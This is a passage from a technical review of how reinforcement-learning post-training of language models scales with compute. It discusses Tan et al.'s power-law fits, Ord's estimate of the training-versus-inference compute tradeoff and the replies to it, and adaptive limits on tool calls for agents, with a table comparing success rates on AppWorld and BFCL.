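Both formulas describe one model at a time. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the share of wrong answers, L, as

L = c(N)·X^(−k(N)), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

X is either the compute used for reinforcement learning or the amount of training data, c and k depend on the number of parameters N, and K_max and N₀ are constants. Larger models learn faster, but k cannot exceed K_max, and the gains diminish beyond 32 billion parameters. Constants fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted the learning curve of the 72-billion-parameter model well. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models.

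This relationship is a power law in the error rate, so it plots as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. Tan and colleagues nevertheless call it log-linear, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues group it with the log-linear law above. The values of k that Tan and colleagues plot go no higher than about 0.12, and at that value halving the error rate takes about 320 times the compute. The formula also implies that errors eventually disappear, whereas Khatri and colleagues' long run levelled off near 65%. It may be accurate within the measured range but misleading far beyond it.

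At equal compute, the larger model usually did better, but the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one at first because it could make more updates. The comparison counts only reinforcement learning compute, and larger models also use more compute in pretraining, so we can't tell from these results how to divide total compute between the two stages. Tan and colleagues also found that models could train on the same problems up to 25 times without significant harm, while 100 repetitions caused overfitting.

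For a fixed model, developers still have to choose how to use the attempts they can afford. Cheng, Xie and colleagues write the budget as

C = P·n·M,

where P is the number of problems per update, n the number of attempts per problem and M the number of updates. In experiments totalling about 120,000 GPU-hours, small groups of attempts gave fast early progress but soon stopped helping, and larger groups overtook them. The best n therefore rose with the budget and then levelled off. On the easy problems it stopped at 512, and even 2,048 attempts brought no further benefit. The choice of P mattered much less.

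The best number of attempts per problem, n, levelled off at a lower value on hard problems than on easy ones. Many hard problems stayed unsolved no matter how often the model tried, so it was better to make more frequent updates on the ones it could sometimes solve. Extra attempts mainly made the model more consistent on easy problems, whereas on hard ones they increased the number of problems it could solve at all.

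In theory, a learner with separate parameters for each problem should use extra compute for more updates rather than more attempts per problem. Cheng, Xie and colleagues think real models differ because their problems share parameters, so progress on one can undo progress on another, much as in ray interference. At equal compute, larger groups of attempts did leave fewer problems completely unsolved. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, but they tested only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed.

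### Ord's estimate: 10,000 times the training for 100 times the inference

A model can also improve by using more inference compute, which is the compute it needs to produce an answer, mostly by writing out longer reasoning. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning compares badly with this. His main data are two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on the AIME:

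1. With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%.
2. With 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, so this line is about half as steep.
3. A line half as steep needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute therefore takes about 10,000 times the training compute.

A later OpenAI chart shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold. The first three tenfold increases were with o1 and the fourth was with its successor, o3. On another chart, o3 matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. Both results are consistent with the estimate.

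The estimate assumes that the lines stay straight over the range being compared, though Ord presumes that they are the middle of a larger S-shaped curve. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the original o1 charts, but a later version restored the relative scale. All the training curves come from one company and one exam. Ord also cites GPT-5, which needs about a third as many tokens as o3. This supports his rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, a figure he infers from the rule itself.

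Ord's rule implies a gain of 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and open data give a similar slope. In the same units, the fits by Cheng, Huang and colleagues give 13 and 22 points for their two runs on the 2024 AIME, and 9 and 11 on the 2025 exam. They used a far smaller model and far less compute than OpenAI, so the slow gains are probably not limited to OpenAI's charts.

Progress was slow partly because the model's answers grew longer during training, so each update took more compute. In the same fits, a tenfold increase in GPU-hours gives a 22% to 31% smaller gain than a tenfold increase in updates.

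A second step in Ord's argument is much weaker. He treats 100 times the pretraining compute as equivalent to 1,000 times the inference compute, and concludes that matching one jump between GPT generations would take a million times more reinforcement learning. One of his two sources for this ratio is Jones's study of Hex, but Jones found that ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search, so 100 times the training would replace about 225 times the search. With that number, Ord's reasoning gives about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning instead of a million.

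Jones's agents also had no pretraining, so all their training compute went into reinforcement learning. In Hex, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved play more than a tenfold increase in search. In Ord's charts, scaling reinforcement learning helps less than scaling inference by the same factor, but the Hex result shows that this is not a general property of reinforcement learning.

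### Replies to the estimate

Reinforcement learning at first used very little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Using ten times as much would have raised its total training compute by only about a third. Ord accepts that the early gains required little extra compute, but argues that this period is ending. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps in ability, from increases of 10 or 100 times, before the period ended.

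A stronger reply is that the ability to use long reasoning is learned. In Ord's comparison of two Claude models, reinforcement learning allowed the later one to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Giving the earlier model that many tokens would not necessarily have had the same effect. An exchange rate between training and inference compute treats them as substitutes, but some of the gain requires both. Ord agrees that longer reasoning may be the most important legacy of reinforcement learning on language models, but he is concerned that developers pay for training once and for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. The reply therefore weakens his comparison of the two kinds of compute, but not his point about the cost of use.

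OpenAI's charts can also support a more optimistic reading. The score kept rising at a similar rate over a 10,000-fold increase in compute and showed no sign of levelling off until it was close to 90%. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a single recipe made most of its gain within about a fourfold increase. The long line in OpenAI's chart could therefore combine several S-shaped curves, each from a better recipe or model than the last. If so, future gains depend on finding better recipes, and extending the line cannot predict them.

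Developers may also have increased compute faster than their supply of good problems, which would flatten the curve through overfitting. In small-scale experiments, Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that with 6,000 training problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem, but with 500 problems it got worse beyond 256. As compute becomes more expensive, writing new problems becomes a better investment, which could make the curve steeper.

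Statements from AI labs in 2026 do not settle the dispute. According to Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Meta reported in April that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose log-linearly with the number of updates. This shows continued progress only on training scores, and the number of updates does not account for any growth in the length of answers. Language models have improved greatly since Ord made his estimate, but better algorithms, more pretraining and longer reasoning could all have contributed. A proper test would need training curves with compute figures, which leading developers often keep confidential.

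### Tasks with many tool calls

A language model can also work as an agent that operates software through a series of tool calls. Each call is an environment interaction, and developers usually limit how many the agent may make in one episode. The agent needs enough calls to finish long tasks, but if the limit is too high, a weak agent wastes calls on pointless actions.

Two schedules from 2025 therefore start with short episodes and lengthen them during training. ScalingInter-RL raises the step limit steadily, and TTI raises it in stages. In ScaleLogic, models similarly needed less training when the depth of the puzzles increased gradually. But ScalingInter-RL and TTI both raise the limit on a timetable, up to a fixed maximum, whether or not the agent can use the extra steps.

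In Elastic Horizon, Zhang and colleagues instead set the limit from the agent's own successes:

1. The learner records the lengths of the last 100 successful episodes.
2. It finds the length that 90% of them do not exceed, and adds 10 steps to leave room for harder tasks.
3. After each update, it moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards that target.

Suppose the limit is 50 steps and 90% of successful episodes take 20 steps or fewer. The target is then 30, which is 10 steps more than those episodes need, so the limit falls to 48 after one update and to about 32 after twenty. If the agent begins to solve longer tasks, the limit rises again. It can rise only because the target includes the extra 10 steps, since no successful episode can exceed the current limit.

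Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld and on BFCL, a test of calling software functions over several turns. The table gives average success rates for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters after training.

| Limit on interactions | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
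| TTI, 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| ScalingInter-RL, 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

Elastic Horizon did best in all four columns, and on AppWorld it used up to 25% fewer tokens per update. One fixed limit does not suit every task, since 50 did better than 15 on AppWorld but worse on BFCL.

However, the comparison leaves out well-chosen fixed limits. When Zhang and colleagues varied the fixed limit on AppWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model's best-of-eight score levelled off at about 60% for limits of 30 and above. Elastic Horizon reached 57% on the same kind of score in the main comparison. It may therefore do no better than a good fixed limit, and its main benefit may be that developers do not have to search for one separately.
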